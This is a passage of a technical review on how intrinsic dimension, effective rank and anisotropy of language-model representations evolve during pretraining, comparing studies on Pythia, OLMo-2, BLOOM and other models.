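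After reaching its maximum, the variation changed differently across model families. It fell by more than 10 percent in ten runs, including OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-1B, where it fell by 53 and 60 percent. The other eleven runs, including all eight Pythia runs, ended within 10 percent of their maximum. The stable Pythia runs are therefore a poor guide to the other families here. The amount of training does not explain the difference. A common estimate of the most compute-efficient amount is 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest Pythia models trained on 93 to 214 times that amount without such a decline, while several other runs passed their maximum before reaching 20 tokens per parameter. Kim suggests the learning-rate schedule, the training data and the architecture as possible causes.

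The standard deviation also ignores the order of the layers, so it would rise just as much if the first and last layers came to need the most directions. Its growth in 20 runs shows that layers become less alike during training, but only the full profile shows whether the middle layers need more directions than the rest.

Kim measured such profiles in 58 models, 16 of which are the endpoints of training runs in the first analysis. In 76 percent of the 58 models, the middle third of the layers needs a larger share of the width than the outer thirds. The exceptions include many models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-0.6B and BLOOM-560M, and larger models from the OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, whose layers differ little.

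Mistral-7B is a useful exception because Cheng and colleagues found a clear middle-layer peak in it, as in Llama-3-8B. A model can evidently have the peak in its residual stream without needing extra width in the middle MLPs. Kim's results support the claim that training makes layers differ, but they do not replicate the growth of the intrinsic dimension peak.

The result also depends on where in the MLP one measures. Kim examined the MLP's output, the update added to the residual stream, in six models from four families. The output was middle-heavy in all six, even in OLMo-2-7B, whose long vectors were not. This fits the results of Joshi and colleagues, who saw their clearest humps when they applied nonlinear estimators to MLP outputs.

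Kim's score depends on the mean of the vectors as well as their spread, because the reconstruction includes the mean. If the vectors at a layer share a large common component, the mean alone points in nearly the right direction, and few principal components are needed to reach 0.99. A common component that grows during training would therefore lower the score even if the differences between vectors stayed the same.

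### Level, sharpness and position

When a peak grows during training, the overall level (the average dimension across layers) may rise, the peak may become sharper (higher relative to that average), and it may move to an earlier or later layer. Adding 5 to every layer's dimension, for example, raises the maximum but makes the peak less sharp and leaves it at the same layer.

Kim found that measuring Qwen3-8B on Chinese instead of English text raised the average share of width by about 6 percentage points but hardly changed the shape of the profile. Cheng and colleagues report that both level and sharpness increased during training in Pythia-6.9B. They do not discuss whether the maximum stayed at the same layer.

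Wang and colleagues published the dimension of every layer at five checkpoints of a separate 8-billion-parameter run, so each of the three changes can be tracked on its own. The averages and ratios below are calculated from their values for the sixteen layers.

| Training step | Average dimension | Maximum dimension | Maximum divided by average | Layer of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 1.43 | 11 |
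| 4,000 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 1.50 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 1.44 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 1.40 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 1.39 | 10 |

The average intrinsic dimension across layers and the sharpness of the peak both rose at first. Between steps 4,000 and 10,000, the average rose slightly further because the early layers were still gaining dimensions, but the peak shrank and became less sharp. Intrinsic dimension was therefore highest at step 10,000 when measured by the average across layers, and at step 4,000 when measured by the maximum.

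The peak's position is harder to judge. The maximum moved from layer 11 to layer 10 after the first checkpoint, but at step 2,000 those two layers differed by only 0.2, about the size of the sampling error. The rest of the curve shows more clearly that the whole hump moved towards the input. Between steps 2,000 and 20,000, dimension rose at every layer up to layer 9 (from 9.4 to 11.6 at layer 7, for example), stayed the same at layer 10 and fell at every later layer (from 12.8 to 11.7 at layer 13). By step 20,000, the hump's average and maximum had almost returned to their starting values.

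The trend in this run differs from that in Pythia-6.9B, where dimension rose at every layer, but several differences between the studies could contribute. Wang and colleagues sampled tokens throughout their texts instead of using one summary vector per sequence. They also used TwoNN, while Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE with larger neighbourhoods, and the models have different architectures. The run also can't show how the peak first formed, because the profile already had its characteristic shape at step 2,000.

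Some profiles have more than one peak, so a single maximum summarizes them poorly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks (2025)* follows an image transformer from random weights through a million training iterations. The trained network has two peaks, which form at different stages of training. Language models often have a second peak near the output too, but it is unclear when in training it forms.

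## Whether dimension falls again later in pretraining

The middle-layer peak of Pythia-6.9B grew during training, but the peak in Wang et al.'s 8-billion-parameter run began to shrink after step 4,000. Other studies are similarly split. Cheng et al. and Joshi et al. describe growth, while two other teams describe growth followed by a decline, which they call compression. The teams measured different vectors in different ways, so several of their results could hold for the same model, but these differences do not explain every conflict.

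### A rise and fall in the average over layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues tracked pretraining in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7 billion parameters, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B. They applied TwoNN to token vectors from Wikipedia text at each checkpoint and averaged the estimates over all layers.

This average rises sharply early in training and then declines. The models kept improving during the decline, so it does not indicate that training was failing. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model first spreads information over many dimensions and later refines it into more compact concepts. This explanation is a guess, because TwoNN only measures distances between vectors, not what they represent.

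Intrinsic dimension can differ a good deal between models of similar size. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher average dimension than BLOOM-1.1B, at its maximum and at the end of training. TinyLlama is wider, has a much smaller vocabulary and was trained on almost nine times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and it usually climbs to its maximum during a warm-up at the start of training. Razzhigaev and colleagues also looked for a correlation between this warm-up and the rise or decline in dimension, and found none. Their sample could hardly have revealed one, because the four BLOOM models all have a warm-up of 375 million tokens and the other two models have warm-ups of 3 and 4 billion. Still, the warm-up takes up 1 percent of training or less in all six models, so it is unlikely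 to cause a decline that comes much later. The slow decay of the learning rate after the warm-up is a better candidate. It lowers the rate to a tenth of its maximum or less in all six models, which could cause a gradual decline in dimension.

### Three phases at the last layer

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked a linear dimension instead. They used checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models (1 and 7 billion parameters, about 4 trillion training tokens) and of Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they recorded the last layer's representation of the last token in each of 15,000 web text sequences of up to 512 tokens. They then used the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to compute RankMe, which in their version equals the effective rank, and the eigenvalue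 decay exponent. Both measures come from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

RankMe first collapses while the learning rate is still rising. It then grows by a factor of two to three as the vectors spread over more directions. Finally, it falls again and the decay exponent rises, because variance concentrates in the leading directions. Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking".

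Li and colleagues mark the phases on plots but don't state the step or token count at which each one begins. The collapse is the easiest to date. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B has a warm-up of 3 billion tokens, which puts the end of its collapse at roughly step 1,400. For OLMo-2-7B, Li and colleagues illustrate the collapse phase with text generated at step 1,000, after 5 billion tokens, when the model repeats the same few words whatever the prompt. At step 920,000, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, it writes coherent sentences. There is no similar evidence for dating the change from expansion to compression, and that change may not be the last. Li and colleagues see signs of another expansion and compression late in the OLMo-2-7B run. In a separate experiment on OLMo-2-1B, they found that RankMe was higher after longer pretraining, which is the opposite of compression.

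The last layer is also a poor place to look for the middle-layer peak. Its vectors feed directly into the final matrix that scores the vocabulary, and in most of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak ends about twelve layers before it. Li and colleagues also computed their two measures at intermediate layers, found the same three phases there, and concluded that the last layer is enough for tracking them.

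*Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of models that train on formal logic before text, reports that RankMe rose and then fell in each of three groups of layers, but at different times and by different amounts. Measuring only the last layer can therefore show that RankMe falls, but not when it falls in the middle of the network. The models that had started on formal logic also had a much lower RankMe in the middle and later stages of language training, so how far RankMe falls depends partly on what a model has learned before.

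### What improves during expansion and compression

To see what models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared five Pythia models, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, with a lookup procedure called an ∞-gram model. To predict a token, the ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in the training data, and counts which tokens follow that stretch there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the stretch was at most four tokens long in 72 percent of cases. Li and colleagues scored memorisation by the rank correlation between each Pythia model's probabilities and those of the ∞-gram model. A high score means that the Pythia model's predictions largely follow the frequencies of short phrases in its training data.

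Memorisation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and levelled off or fell slightly during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time memorisation levelled off, so most of the gain came during the compression. Li and colleagues infer that models learn short phrases during the expansion and learn to use longer context during the compression.

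The TriviaQA result has other possible explanations. Its questions test factual recall, and a model may need to see a fact many times before it can produce the answer. The tests are also scored differently. SciQ gives a model four options, so partial knowledge raises accuracy, whereas a free-form TriviaQA answer gets no credit unless it is correct. A steady gain in knowledge could therefore look sudden on TriviaQA and gradual on SciQ, with no change in how the model uses context.

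Li and colleagues also correlated SciQ accuracy with RankMe across checkpoints. The coefficients were between −0.64 and −0.89 for the five Pythia models and −0.62 for OLMo-2-1B, so checkpoints with a lower effective rank tended to answer better. But accuracy also rose during the expansion, when RankMe was rising, so the negative coefficients probably mean that most of the sampled checkpoints lie in the compression phase. The p-values correspond to about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model and are valid only if the checkpoints are independent, but each checkpoint continues from the one before. Almost any quantity that drifts steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

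One of Li and colleagues' experiments makes it harder to credit compression for the gains. When they removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B's representations, SciQ accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy dropped to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. OLMo-2-7B went from 0.970 to 0.966 without the top ten and to 0.155 with only the top ten. Removing the top fifty also made little difference. They take this as a reason to prefer measures that use the whole spectrum, which is fair. The results also mean that SciQ answers barely depend on the directions in which compression concentrates the variance.

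### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues explain the phases with a small model that they can analyse exactly. It turns each input into a feature vector by a linear map and scores the possible classes with a second matrix. Classes play the part of vocabulary tokens. Let F be the matrix of feature vectors, one row per example, and W the matrix of class vectors. A holds the errors: the predicted probability of each class, minus 1 for the correct one. Gradient descent on the usual next-token loss, called cross-entropy, then changes the two matrices as follows, where η is the learning rate:

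dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ and dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A

These equations make FᵀF and WWᵀ change at the same rate. If the two products are equal at the start, they remain equal, so F and W stretch along the same directions of the feature space by the same amounts. Those amounts are the singular values σᵢ, and each of them follows

dσᵢ/dt = η eᵢ σᵢ

where eᵢ is the amount of remaining error that stretching direction i would reduce. A direction therefore grows in proportion to its present size. At the start of training, the number of examples in the most common class limits eᵢ, so frequent classes drive the early learning.

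In simulations, the frequent classes separate first, while F and W line up. The features then expand as the model grows more confident about those classes, and the effective rank rises. The rare classes separate last, and if the feature space has fewer dimensions than classes, they have to reuse directions that already carry other information. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value grows faster than the next one, and the effective rank falls.

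That fall depends on more of the remaining error lying along the dominant directions, which results from uneven class frequencies and a shortage of dimensions. If eᵢ were the same in every direction, all the singular values would grow in proportion to their size, and each direction would keep its share of the variance. The control runs fit this account. With equally frequent classes, or with three dimensions for four classes, the effective rank kept rising. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, it rose and soon levelled off. Real language models meet all the conditions for compression, since word frequencies are very uneven and models have far fewer dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary. Pythia-2.8B, for example, has 2,560 dimensions for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

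The toy model's inputs are unrelated to one another, so learning one example never changes the prediction for another, which Li and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The model also has a single layer of features that feeds straight into the classifier, so it is a model of the last layer. A middle layer has many more layers between it and the vocabulary, and the equations don't require it to compress.

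### Where the studies differ

The table compares the main checkpoint studies of residual-stream dimension.

| Study | Models | Vectors | Measure | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | last tokens, every layer | GRIDE | higher at every layer |
| Joshi and colleagues | Pythia family | last tokens, every layer | nearest-neighbour estimators | hump emerges |
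| Razzhigaev and colleagues | BLOOM, Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama | tokens from throughout the text, average over layers | TwoNN | decline |
| Wang and colleagues | 8B model with routed feed-forward blocks | tokens from throughout the text, every layer | TwoNN | lower peak, higher early layers |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo-2, Pythia | last tokens, mainly the last layer | effective rank | decline, with some later rises in OLMo-2 |

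A study whose first checkpoint is at step 1,000 cannot detect an earlier dip. Cheng and colleagues started at step 512, which is about a third of the way through warm-up if Pythia-6.9B has the same warm-up as Pythia-2.8B. If dimension had collapsed before then, they would have seen only the recovery. The growth in dimension they observed is therefore compatible with the initial collapse that Li and colleagues found and with the early dip that Lee and colleagues report in Pythia.

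The collapse may also require random starting weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes 28-layer models trained to forecast time series. In a model with random initial weights, effective rank collapsed and then expanded. A model that started from the weights of a trained language model seems to have skipped the collapse, and its effective rank fell moderately. A series of checkpoints that begins after the first few hundred steps may likewise start after the collapse.

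Leaving out the earliest checkpoints can greatly change the results of a related analysis. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted one shared dictionary of features to the final matrix of Pythia-1B at many checkpoints, and 24.1 percent of those features peaked early and then decayed. In a new dictionary fitted to checkpoints of the same model from step 256 onwards, only 0.02 percent did. Dimension estimates are safer because each checkpoint gets its own, so leaving out early checkpoints can hide a dip but can't change the later values.

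**Linear and nonlinear measures.** Effective rank can fall while intrinsic dimension rises. Suppose a cloud of points varies equally in ten directions. Training then adds five directions with the same variance and multiplies the variance of one original direction by twenty. The intrinsic dimension rises from 10 to 15, but the effective rank drops from 10 to about 5.8. So the compression that Li and colleagues found and the growth that Cheng and colleagues found could both occur in Pythia-6.9B, which both teams studied. Confirming this would require comparing both measures on the same vectors.

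Nonlinear dimension can also fall during training, so the choice of measure does not explain every decline. In grokking experiments, a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. *Less is More* (2025) reports that in such experiments, a local estimate of intrinsic dimension on the training set fell as accuracy on held-out examples rose. This setting is very different from pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens.

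The average intrinsic dimension across layers can fall while the middle-layer peak grows, because dimension can fall in some layers while rising in others, as it did in Wang and colleagues' run. It also did so in the image transformer in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, which had formed its first peak by 260,000 iterations. Over the next 740,000 iterations, intrinsic dimension fell slightly from 25 to 24.2 at the low point in the middle of the network and rose from 24.3 to 28 near layer 41.

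Averaging can't reconcile Razzhigaev and colleagues with Cheng and colleagues, however. If intrinsic dimension rises at every layer, the average must rise too.

**Choice of tokens.** Among the nonlinear studies, the two that found a decline used tokens from throughout the text, and the two that describe growth used last tokens. This could well explain the disagreement, because the vectors of individual words might become less varied while the vectors that summarise whole sequences become more varied. But the scale of measurement also differs, since both studies that found a decline used TwoNN and Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE. If training removes small-scale variation, TwoNN could fall while GRIDE rises on the same vectors. Joshi and colleagues used TwoNN among other estimators on last tokens and describe no late decline, which slightly favours the choice of tokens as the explanation.

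Using every token also means including the first position in each sequence. Later tokens often attend heavily to that position, and its vector can become unlike all the others, so *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* leaves it out. Last-token clouds avoid the problem as long as the sequences have more than one token.

Compression does not seem to be limited to certain model families. Kim found late declines in OLMo-2 and BLOOM but none in Pythia. However, Li and colleagues found compression in every Pythia model they tested, and Razzhigaev and colleagues, four of whose six models are BLOOM models, describe a rise and decline in Pythia-2.8B too. Kim's score measures how much the layers differ from one another, so it can stay level while the dimension of all the layers falls.

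### The conflict that remains

The early collapse and late fall in effective rank need not contradict the growth of the middle-layer peak. It is harder to explain why average intrinsic dimension fell in Pythia-2.8B but rose at every layer in Pythia-6.9B. Both results come from nonlinear estimators, and neither averaging nor a missing early checkpoint explains the difference. The two models differ in size, and Cheng and colleagues used the version trained on data without near-duplicates, but the choice of tokens and the scale of measurement seem likelier causes. Sparse sampling may also explain part of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues have no checkpoint between steps 64,000 and 143,000, so they would miss a maximum in that interval followed by a small decline.

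The only evidence that the peak itself falls late in pretraining is the run by Wang and colleagues. One experiment on Pythia could separate most of the remaining explanations. At every tenth checkpoint from step 4,000 on, it would build one point cloud from last tokens and another from tokens throughout the same texts, then compute GRIDE at each layer for several neighbourhood sizes, starting with the TwoNN setting. If dimension fell in only one kind of cloud, the choice of tokens would be the likely explanation. If it fell only in the smallest neighbourhoods, the likely explanation would be the scale. If the dimension of the middle layers fell in both clouds at every scale, the growth reported for Pythia-6.9B would need another explanation.

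## How anisotropy develops across layers during pretraining

Besides intrinsic dimension, Razzhigaev and colleagues measured anisotropy, as the top variance share, at every layer of two kinds of transformer, decoders and encoders. Decoders are the left-to-right models discussed so far. In encoders such as BERT, each token can also attend to the tokens after it, and the model learns by filling in hidden words.

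All the decoders examined, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama-2 and Falcon models, had a bell-shaped profile, with higher anisotropy in the middle layers than at either end. In the encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), anisotropy differed little between layers.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also plotted the profile at several checkpoints of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B. In both models, anisotropy grew during pretraining and then stabilised. They don't state the step at which the growth ended.

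The bell shape may be specific to their measurement, which pools token vectors from all positions and centres them. The average cosine that Schulte and Rügamer computed from uncentred last-token vectors is not bell-shaped.

### One dominant direction in a high-dimensional layer

In decoders, the middle layers seem to have both the highest intrinsic dimension and the most variance along a single direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that this direction can hold more than 90 percent of the variance. Both can be true because the two measures depend on different properties of the representations.

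If a cloud of points has a variance of 1 in each of fifteen independent directions, its top variance share is 1/15, or about 0.07. Stretching the cloud tenfold along one of those directions raises the variance there to 100. The top variance share then rises to 100/114, or about 0.88, and the participation ratio drops from 15 to about 1.3.

Stretching the cloud hardly changes the ratio between neighbour distances. The cloud fills ten times the volume, so its density falls to a tenth. In fifteen dimensions, this moves both the nearest and the second-nearest neighbour about 17 percent farther away, because 10^(1/15) is about 1.17. The median ratio stays at 2^(1/15), or about 1.05, and TwoNN still gives an estimate of 15.

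This calculation assumes even density around each point. In a real sample the neighbours are farther apart, so the estimate would fall somewhat. An extreme stretch would spread the points out along a line and bring the estimate close to 1.

A few unusual points can have the same effect as a stretched axis. Suppose two of 4,096 vectors have a length of 1,000 and point the same way, while the rest have a length of about 1 and unrelated directions. The two long vectors alone raise the top variance share above 0.99, but they contribute only two of the 4,096 ratios that TwoNN uses.

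High anisotropy in the middle layers is therefore not evidence against the intrinsic dimension peak. It also doesn't explain the peak, because neither change in these examples raises intrinsic dimension.

### Rare tokens

An early explanation of anisotropy concerns the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) studied a translation model that used the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them at the output. Nearly all pairs of its embeddings had a positive cosine similarity, so they lay in a narrow cone.

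At each prediction, training pulls the embedding of the correct token towards the last-layer vector and pushes every other embedding away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so training mostly pushes its embedding away. If all the last-layer vectors lie on one side of the origin, some direction leads away from all of them, and the embeddings of rare tokens drift in that direction. Gao and colleagues prove that the embedding of a token that never occurs would keep moving this way without limit if nothing else restrained it.

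This mechanism predicts that anisotropy grows during training, because the pushes accumulate. It doesn't predict a maximum in the middle layers, because it acts on the matrix at the two ends of the network. Sharing that matrix can't be necessary for the growth, because anisotropy grew in Pythia-2.8B, which doesn't share it, as well as in BLOOM-3B, which does.

Centring also weakens this explanation, because it removes any drift that all the vectors share. Rare tokens may help explain a high average cosine, but they explain the bell-shaped profile poorly.

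### Self-attention

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether rare tokens are the only cause of anisotropy. They measured the average cosine in models that read characters or bytes, which have no large vocabulary of rare words. All of these models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic. In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. Two of the four vision transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, while most of the convolutional vision networks, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, were close to isotropic.

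Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the transformer. They fed random token embeddings into a single untrained layer and added the same vector to every embedding. The outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. As they made the added vector longer, attention became sharper, with each token's attention weights concentrated on fewer tokens.

To see whether this also happens during training, they tracked the queries and keys in checkpoints of a BERT model. Attention computes these two vectors for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first attends to the second. In most attention heads, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, which made the dot products larger in magnitude, and attention became sharper at every layer.

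Godey and colleagues conclude that anisotropy helps a transformer attend sharply. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

Their account predicts that anisotropy grows during training from a slight tendency in the untrained layers. But if each layer adds a little anisotropy, it should increase with depth and not fall again towards the output. Attention alone also can't explain why only decoders have the bell-shaped profile, since encoders use attention too. The training evidence comes from an encoder, the type with the flatter profile.

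### A few very large coordinates

The best explanation for the bell shape is a small number of extremely large values in the residual stream, known as massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they appear only in intermediate layers and only in a few coordinates, which become large together. They usually occur on the first token of a sequence.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show why such a token must dominate the variance. Place the vectors of one prompt in a matrix, one row per token, without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The direction of the first vector accounts for at least M of the total M + R, and the top direction accounts for at least as much as any other. Therefore

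top share ≥ M / (M + R)

If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, M is a million times the squared length of each other vector, and R is a thousand times that squared length. The top share is then at least 0.999, and subtracting the mean hardly changes it. If the first vector is ten times as long as the others, the lower bound on the top share is 0.09.

The first token's vector goes through a similar range of relative sizes in real decoders. It typically becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the other tokens' vectors somewhere in the first six layers and stays large through the middle of the network. In roughly the last 15 percent of layers, the other vectors grow until the first token's is less than ten times as large. Anisotropy is therefore high in the middle layers and lower at both ends.

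An experiment on Llama-3-8B supports the causal claim. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the update that the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, that token's vector stayed within about twice the length of the other tokens' vectors. The entropy of the variance shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, remained at 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M, the vector grows in more than one stage, and they had to delete the updates at every stage to prevent the compression fully.

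Massive activations also give reason to expect anisotropy to grow during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are absent at initialisation, often peak early in training and then decline. Similarly, *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, found that the largest values in the residual stream of small Pythia models increase rapidly, level off and then slowly decline. These values are low in the first two blocks, higher in the middle layers and low again at the end.

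A decline in these values is compatible with the stable anisotropy that Razzhigaev and colleagues found, because once one vector dominates the variance, its exact length has little effect on the top variance share. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, halving the length of the first vector lowers the guaranteed share only from 0.999 to 0.996.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues dated the change more closely by feeding one maths problem to nine checkpoints of Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The large first-token vector and the low entropy appeared together around step 1,000 and persisted to the end of training. They tested no checkpoints between steps 1 and 1,000, so the change could have come at any point in that interval.

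Razzhigaev and colleagues don't mention removing first tokens from their Wikipedia vectors, so these tokens may well produce much of the bell shape. Last-token clouds exclude them, which could explain why Schulte and Rügamer found no comparable rise in the middle layers. If first tokens are responsible, the dominant direction and the intrinsic dimension peak partly describe different tokens. Recomputing the top variance share at each layer without first tokens would test this. Encoders would need a separate explanation, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied only decoders.

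### Bernas and colleagues on training along the data surface

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a more general cause in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They argue that training strengthens the directions in which representations already vary most, beginning with those of frequent tokens.

Bernas and colleagues first measured how far each token's embedding moved from its average position across the checkpoints after warm-up. This distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency in four Pythia and two SmolLM2 models, so the embeddings of frequent tokens tended to move less. In the encoder EuroBERT, the correlation was about −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter version and +0.1 for the 610-million-parameter version. They call EuroBERT a weaker case of the same effect, and suggest that its training method and balanced multilingual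 data reduce the influence of frequent tokens. However, the larger version's correlation is positive, so it supports their claim only through secondary statistics.

The analysis treats the checkpoints as random samples of where a token's embedding could be, but each checkpoint develops from the one before. A frequent token receives more updates, so its embedding may settle sooner. Low variation across checkpoints also doesn't show that a token's contextual vectors vary little within one checkpoint.

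The next step is geometric. Suppose the vectors near some point μ lie on a smooth curved surface. The displacement of a vector x from μ then has a tangent part v, which runs along the surface, and a normal part n, which appears because the surface curves away:

x − μ = v + n, where the length of n is roughly proportional to the square of the length of v

On a circle of radius 1, for example, moving 0.1 along the tangent takes you about 0.005 away from the circle. Halving the distance moved cuts the distance from the circle to about a quarter. So if frequent tokens stay close to their centre, their displacements are almost entirely along the tangent.

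The gradient for a weight matrix is a product of the error signal and the matrix's input, so a small input component gives a small gradient. Bernas and colleagues conclude from this that training changes the weights mainly along tangent directions. The network then responds more strongly to those directions, which can concentrate later gradients in them even more.

The derivation gives only upper bounds for both gradients, so it does not prove that the normal gradient is smaller than the tangent gradient. The tangent gradient could be far below its bound, for instance if the errors of different examples cancel out.

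Bernas and colleagues tested the idea in ten encoders and decoders. For each of 24 tokens per model, they applied PCA to the token's activations from early checkpoints and used the top four to twelve directions to approximate the tangent directions. They then computed the model's training gradients on other texts and measured how much of the gradients' squared norm lay in those directions. As a control, they repeated the measurement with an equal number of directions perpendicular to them.

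In the first 30 percent of training, the tangent directions in the middle layer of OLMo-1B had 59 times as much squared gradient per direction as the controls. In the last 30 percent, they had 22 times as much. This ratio usually fell during training, but in the middle layer of ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder, it rose from 66 to 337.

They also removed each set of directions and measured how even the remaining gradient spectrum was, using IsoScore*, the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In OLMo-1B's middle layer, removing the tangent directions raised the score by 16 percent early in training and 2 percent late in training. Removing the control directions changed it by about 0.1 percent or less.

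The controls match the number of directions but not their variance. PCA picks the directions in which the activations vary most, and the gradients in this test are products of errors and those activations. Even if the errors were unrelated to the input, we would expect a direction with 59 times the variance to have 59 times the squared gradient. The result confirms that gradients are larger where activations vary more, which is part of the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that this causes anisotropy to grow. Dividing each gradient by the variance along its direction would make the test more informative.

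Bernas and colleagues also examined how token embeddings change between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, early changes to the embedding of "to" were concentrated in its tangent directions at 129 times the level expected by chance, compared with 3.7 times for the rarer "into". Some concentration is unavoidable because they derived these directions from the same sequence of embeddings, but the difference between the tokens fits their emphasis on frequency.

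Their account predicts that anisotropy grows mostly early in training. It does not explain a maximum in the middle layers, and it favours all the tangent directions rather than a single one.

### Whether the two changes coincide

The appendix to the same paper gives dimension estimates during training for the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer of three models. The values for Pythia-410M, rounded here, cover most of its training run.

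| Layer | TwoNN, steps 10,000–22,000 | TwoNN, steps 126,000–138,000 | Effective rank, steps 10,000–22,000 | Effective rank, steps 126,000–138,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 45 | 142 | 128 |
| Middle | 76 | 68 | 261 | 204 |
| Last | 16 | 12 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Intrinsic dimension was highest in the middle layer throughout, as in the studies of the residual stream. But only the last layer had a single direction that held at least 70 percent of the variance. The middle layer needed more than 100 directions to reach that share. SmolLM2-360M had the same pattern. In EuroBERT-210M, the effective rank of the middle layer fell from 164 to 3 within the first 180,000 steps.

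Bernas and colleagues found the decoders most concentrated at the end and the encoder in the middle, nearly the reverse of what Razzhigaev and colleagues found. But the two studies used different vectors. Bernas and colleagues took MLP activations from 100 short Wikipedia samples and broke them down into 600 components before estimating any dimension. The residual stream carries a large first-token vector from layer to layer, so the middle MLPs don't have to produce it again. The results of Bernas and colleagues therefore don't refute the bell-shaped profile, and their TwoNN values are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues.

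The Pythia-410M estimates also begin at step 10,000, long after massive activations appear. After that step, the middle layer lost about 11 percent of its intrinsic dimension and 22 percent of its effective rank, so these estimates don't show the intrinsic dimension peak growing along with anisotropy.

Razzhigaev and colleagues saw both anisotropy and the layer-averaged intrinsic dimension rise early in the training of Pythia-2.8B and BLOOM-3B. Later, the average intrinsic dimension fell while anisotropy stayed level.

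In one study of Pythia-6.9B, the dominant first-token direction was present around step 1,000. In another, Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors kept rising long after that. None of the studies discussed here shows anisotropy and the middle-layer peak in intrinsic dimension rising at the same steps in the same model. The Pythia-6.9B results suggest that the two develop at different times, although the two studies used different texts and different tokens.

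## Whether the change in dimension coincides with gains on language tasks

If the geometry of a model's representations reflects what the model has learned about language, the two should change at around the same time. Lee and colleagues found that Pythia's intrinsic dimension dips just before step 1,000, at about the same step that scores on language tests begin to rise. But much else changes in the first 1 percent of Pythia's training, including the learning rate, so this timing is only weak evidence of a causal link. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) had already described a similar sequence in BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, and they also intervened in training to see what the new ability depended on.

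### Sentences with a known number of choices

Lee and colleagues followed three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, through training. Most of their texts were the template sentences described earlier, filled from lists of 50 words each. A coupling factor k, from 1 to 4, sets how many neighbouring slots they tied together.

One possible sentence begins "The bad British doctor walks the tiny hard yellow lion". With k = 1, each of the eight variable words in this part is chosen separately, so "British" could change to "French" without affecting the others. With k = 4, "bad", "British", "doctor" and "walks" form a single unit because each is the second word in its list. Changing "bad" to "good", the first word in its list, changes the other three as well and gives "The good American teacher feeds". The words "tiny", "hard", "yellow" and "lion" are all fourth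 in their lists, so they form another unit. With k = 3, the sentence can't occur because "walks" belongs to the same unit as the next two slots, so "the small rough" would have to follow it.

Coupling reduces the number of independent choices from twelve to six, four or three, without changing the frequency of any word. These counts are the team's, but the printed template has thirteen variable slots, so the true numbers may be slightly higher. As a control, the team also shuffled the words of each sentence. Each of the eight conditions had 50,000 sentences, split into five sets of 10,000. To check that the results did not depend on the template, the team repeated the measurements on 50,000 passages of 16 words from the Pile, without coupling.

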